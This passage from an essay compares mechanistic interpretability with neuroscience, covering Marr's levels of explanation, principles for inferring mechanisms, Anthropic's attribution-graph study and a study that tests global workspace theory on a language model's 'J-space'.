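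Sharkey's own history of the field makes it harder to claim that the field inherited its concepts from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had noticed mixed selectivity perhaps as early as 1998. Sharkey dates the first identification of polysemantic units in deep networks to 2016, and says they caused a crisis for researchers who had hoped to explain networks one unit at a time. A field that had inherited the neuroscientists' concepts should have expected such units. Sharkey calls this a curious deviation, and later wrote that more familiarity with the older work might have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount.

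A commenter with a background in neuroscience argued that some of the parallels are superficial. Turning something up or down is the most basic experiment in nearly every science, so interpretability researchers would surely have thought of ablation without neuroscience. Most sciences also try to break functions into more precise ones. The commenter added that many of the supposedly neuroscientific ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when the study of brains, minds and artificial networks was less divided than it is now.

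This is a good objection to inferring descent from resemblance, and it applies even more to Kästner and Crook's strategy than to Sharkey's list. A biochemist can decompose, localize and recompose fermentation by breaking it down into reactions, assigning each reaction to an enzyme, and then running the process in a test tube with purified enzymes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) cite Kästner and Crook for the idea of a coordinated strategy and describe it as something like the scientific method. They note that mechanistic explanations are common in biology, physics, cognitive science and even economics.

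The strategy claim still rules out much of what people in explainable AI do. Kästner and Crook compare interpretability with the life sciences in general and contrast it with the divide-and-conquer approach. A researcher who uses LIME to explain one decision, for example, doesn't look for a network's functional parts or put them back together. But the claim can't establish a special relationship with neuroscience, since it would describe a biochemist equally well.

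Interpretability is closer to neuroscience than to biochemistry because neuroscientists and interpretability researchers usually assume that activity patterns represent something. A biochemist can explain fermentation without asking what an enzyme stands for. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Decoding, tuning experiments and RSA all try to connect vehicles with contents. These methods would be of little use in explaining fermentation, so they are what make interpretability resemble neuroscience in particular.

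### Levels of explanation

Several researchers want interpretability to adopt a framework that the vision scientist David Marr developed for explaining information-processing systems. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the framework's three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the level of algorithm and representation, it might represent numbers as decimal digits, add the last digits first and carry when a sum reaches ten. At the level of implementation, it might use gears or silicon.

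He and colleagues think that interpretability researchers have worked mostly on implementation and neglected the computational level. Knowing a network's training task is not enough to know what it computes, though engineers who chose the task may assume it is. For example, networks trained to recognise objects in photographs have learned to rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. Careful tests of behaviour can reveal this reliance on texture before anyone examines the network's internals.

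The levels of goal and algorithm are not always easy to separate. If a network uses texture to recognise objects, one could say that its goal is to recognise objects and its algorithm is based on texture, or that its real goal is to recognise textures. He and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably divide the levels in different ways. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, a part of one mechanism is often a mechanism with parts of its own, and they think the best level of description depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

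Vilas and colleagues apply the framework to a language model that completes "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation and has to supply the missing attribute. One possible algorithm raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject, does the same for the relation, adds the scores and picks the highest. With invented numbers:

| Attribute | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total |
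|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Euro | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Vilas and colleagues add a level between the algorithm and its implementation for the basic operations that the system combines. Here the operation could be a kind of memory lookup, in which one vector detects "France" and a paired vector raises the scores of France's attributes. The model's middle layers could implement this lookup. A researcher can test the hypothesis by checking whether specific vectors respond to the subject and whether their partners promote the right attributes.

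They also want such hypotheses to face severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. A sentiment probe on BERT beat chance, but this was not a severe test because probes on randomized copies of BERT beat chance too.

Vilas and colleagues draw on the same framework to criticise the kind of strategy that Kästner and Crook admire. Olah has described mechanistic interpretability as a way to study networks without choosing theories in advance, working upwards from the smallest parts. Neuroscientists tried something similar when they set out to map the brain's connections in detail, hoping that explanations of thought would emerge from the map. Vilas and colleagues cite the verdict that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason is that a circuit rarely corresponds to a single cognitive function. Another is that even a bottom-up project relies on assumptions about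 which parts to record and which behaviours to study, and these go untested if they are unstated.

Their positive example is speech processing. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits contribute to it, but they understood each structure's role better only after hypothesising a series of computational steps. This is a reason to combine work from both directions, which Kästner and Crook's account allows. The curve circuit was easier to find from the bottom up because anyone can recognise a curve, whereas it is much less obvious what to look for in a model that recalls facts.

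In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) draw on the history of psychology instead. In the 1950s, behaviourists tried to explain human behaviour entirely through stimuli and responses, until other psychologists argued that language, problem-solving and working memory required a theory of internal representations. Davies and Khakzar see a similar change in interpretability, from tools that explain a network's outputs to research on its representations and algorithms. Kästner and Crook draw a similar contrast, but they compare interpretability with biology rather than cognitive science.

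### A logic of inference

Hu and colleagues propose transferring something more specific than a strategy and more general than a method. They set out five principles for getting from a measurement to a claim about a mechanism, plus a preliminary one, that every result depends on how the researcher measured it:

1. Treat the choice of what to explain with, such as a unit, a circuit or a whole population, as a hypothesis.
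2. Distinguish information that a system represents from information it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the roles of different parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and reconsider the first choice if necessary.

The evidence for a parallel is uneven. Hu and colleagues support each of the first three principles with a result from a brain and a similar one from a network. For example, they pair categories that were decoded from a brain but don't predict behaviour with linguistic properties that a network doesn't need. They rely on the mice whose hemispheres restored each other's plans for the fourth principle, and only on network experiments for the fifth. In one of these network experiments, a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively consistent during training and across model sizes,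 even when different components carried it out.

Hu and colleagues also describe how the two fields made the same mistakes in the same order. Neuroscientists first hoped to explain perception with highly selective cells, and later turned to populations of neurons and how their activity changes over time. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers who studied image networks also began with selective units, despite the precedents from neuroscience, and only later found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

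This repetition suggests that much of the likeness comes from the problem. Anyone who studies a large network of connected elements will notice the selective ones first, because they are the easiest to describe. If interpretability researchers had simply adopted neuroscience's strategy, they could have skipped that stage. Strategies, like methods, can therefore be similar even when neither was copied from the other.

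### If nobody understands the brain either

Neuroscience has not yet explained the brain, so a critic may reasonably ask why anyone should copy its research programme. Kästner and Crook accept the premise but give three reasons to be more optimistic about AI systems: researchers know a network's architecture, training data and weights, they can intervene with complete precision, and they can choose to build networks that are easier to study. The third reason goes beyond the biological analogy, because designing a network to be easier to study is engineering rather than a way of investigating an existing organism.

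The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because Jonas and Kording had similar advantages with their microprocessor, and the methods of neuroscience still did not reveal its design. Kästner and Crook could answer that Jonas and Kording mostly applied the methods one after another, without using each result to design the next experiment. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that a coordinated team would have succeeded. The curve circuit is better evidence for the strategy, though it covers only a small part of one network.

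In a comment on Sharkey's essay, Adam Shai was more pessimistic. Researchers have had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on for several years, and he saw their limited progress as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Sharkey agreed that it may be wrong but thought the right one might be quite close to current ideas. He argued that slow progress in neuroscience doesn't show how far from those ideas researchers need to look.

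### The biology of a language model

In the Anthropic study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared their difficulties with those of biologists. They see training as similar to evolution, which has simple basic principles but has produced intricate mechanisms.

Their method produces attribution graphs, which, according to Willison's (2025) blog summary of the work, connect interpretable features into a chain of intermediate steps between a particular prompt and the model's response. The model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Hu and colleagues, in their fifth principle, tell researchers to look for this kind of regularity.

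The study fits Kästner and Crook's claim well. It breaks a response down into features and traces how they interact, as the curve detector team did with units. Its title refers to biology in general, but the title is not evidence of where its methods came from.

### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

The second study is harder to classify as sharing methods or strategy, because it borrows a theory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly out of awareness. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read.

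In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic writes that a neural version of global workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, "inspired much of our work". Gurnee and colleagues took from the theory a list of properties to test. According to the theory, a person can report accessible information, summon it deliberately, reason with it and use it for many different tasks, and it makes up only a small part of what the brain processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a language model has subjective experience.

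To find representations that a model could report, they developed the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the words the model produces, now or later. Let $h_{\text{final}}$ be the activations at the last layer, and let $t$ and $t'$ be an earlier and a later position in the text (or the same position). The lens averages the derivatives over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

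$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

Multiplying an activation pattern by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words the pattern tends to make the model output.

Averaging across contexts distinguishes a general readiness to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose that strengthening one direction changes the score for "Spanish" by 2, 1, 3 and 2 in four contexts, and strengthening another changes it by 8, −3, −2 and −3. The second direction has the largest single effect, but its average is 0 and the first direction's is 2, so only the first would count as ready for report.

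Gurnee and colleagues call patterns made of a few such directions the J-space, and they found that it does more than prepare words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence. The J-space contained 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither.

In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

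The lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's words, so one would expect changing them to affect the model's answers. But the selection doesn't guarantee that the model will keep writing in Spanish. The continued Spanish is therefore better evidence than the changed answers for a division between flexible and automatic processing, and the theory predicted this result. When the researchers suppressed most of the J-space, the model could also still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

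They also tested the theory by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without any interruption, and removing the new representations from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

The match with the brain is incomplete. In people, information enters the workspace through a sudden jump in activity that Dehaene and Naccache call ignition, and feedback loops then sustain the activity. A language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggested showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. Gurnee and colleagues later found something similar with ambiguous inputs, where early layers represented the ambiguity and the J-space soon settled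 on one interpretation.

The J-space also seems larger than the human workspace. It can hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But many of these concepts are aspects of the same idea, and a further analysis put the number of coherent ideas at about six.

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited their commentary, so they are not neutral judges of its success. The results also don't show that the theory is right about people, since other theories of conscious access may predict some of the same properties.

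This kind of borrowing doesn't depend on shared methods, because the Jacobian lens needs exact derivatives and refines an earlier tool for language models. It is also more specific than a shared strategy, because "decompose and localize" gives no particular reason to test whether a model keeps writing in Spanish. Kästner and Crook's contrast between methods and strategies leaves out a third possibility, that one field can supply the other with hypotheses.

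The exchange has already raised the question for neuroscientists of whether the brain's workspace has its own neurons. The original version of the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, concentrated in the prefrontal cortex and similar areas. The J-space instead uses overlapping directions in units that also carry other information. Dehaene and Naccache still expect the brain to have dedicated cells, but they want recordings from large numbers of prefrontal neurons to test whether it uses a code like the model's.
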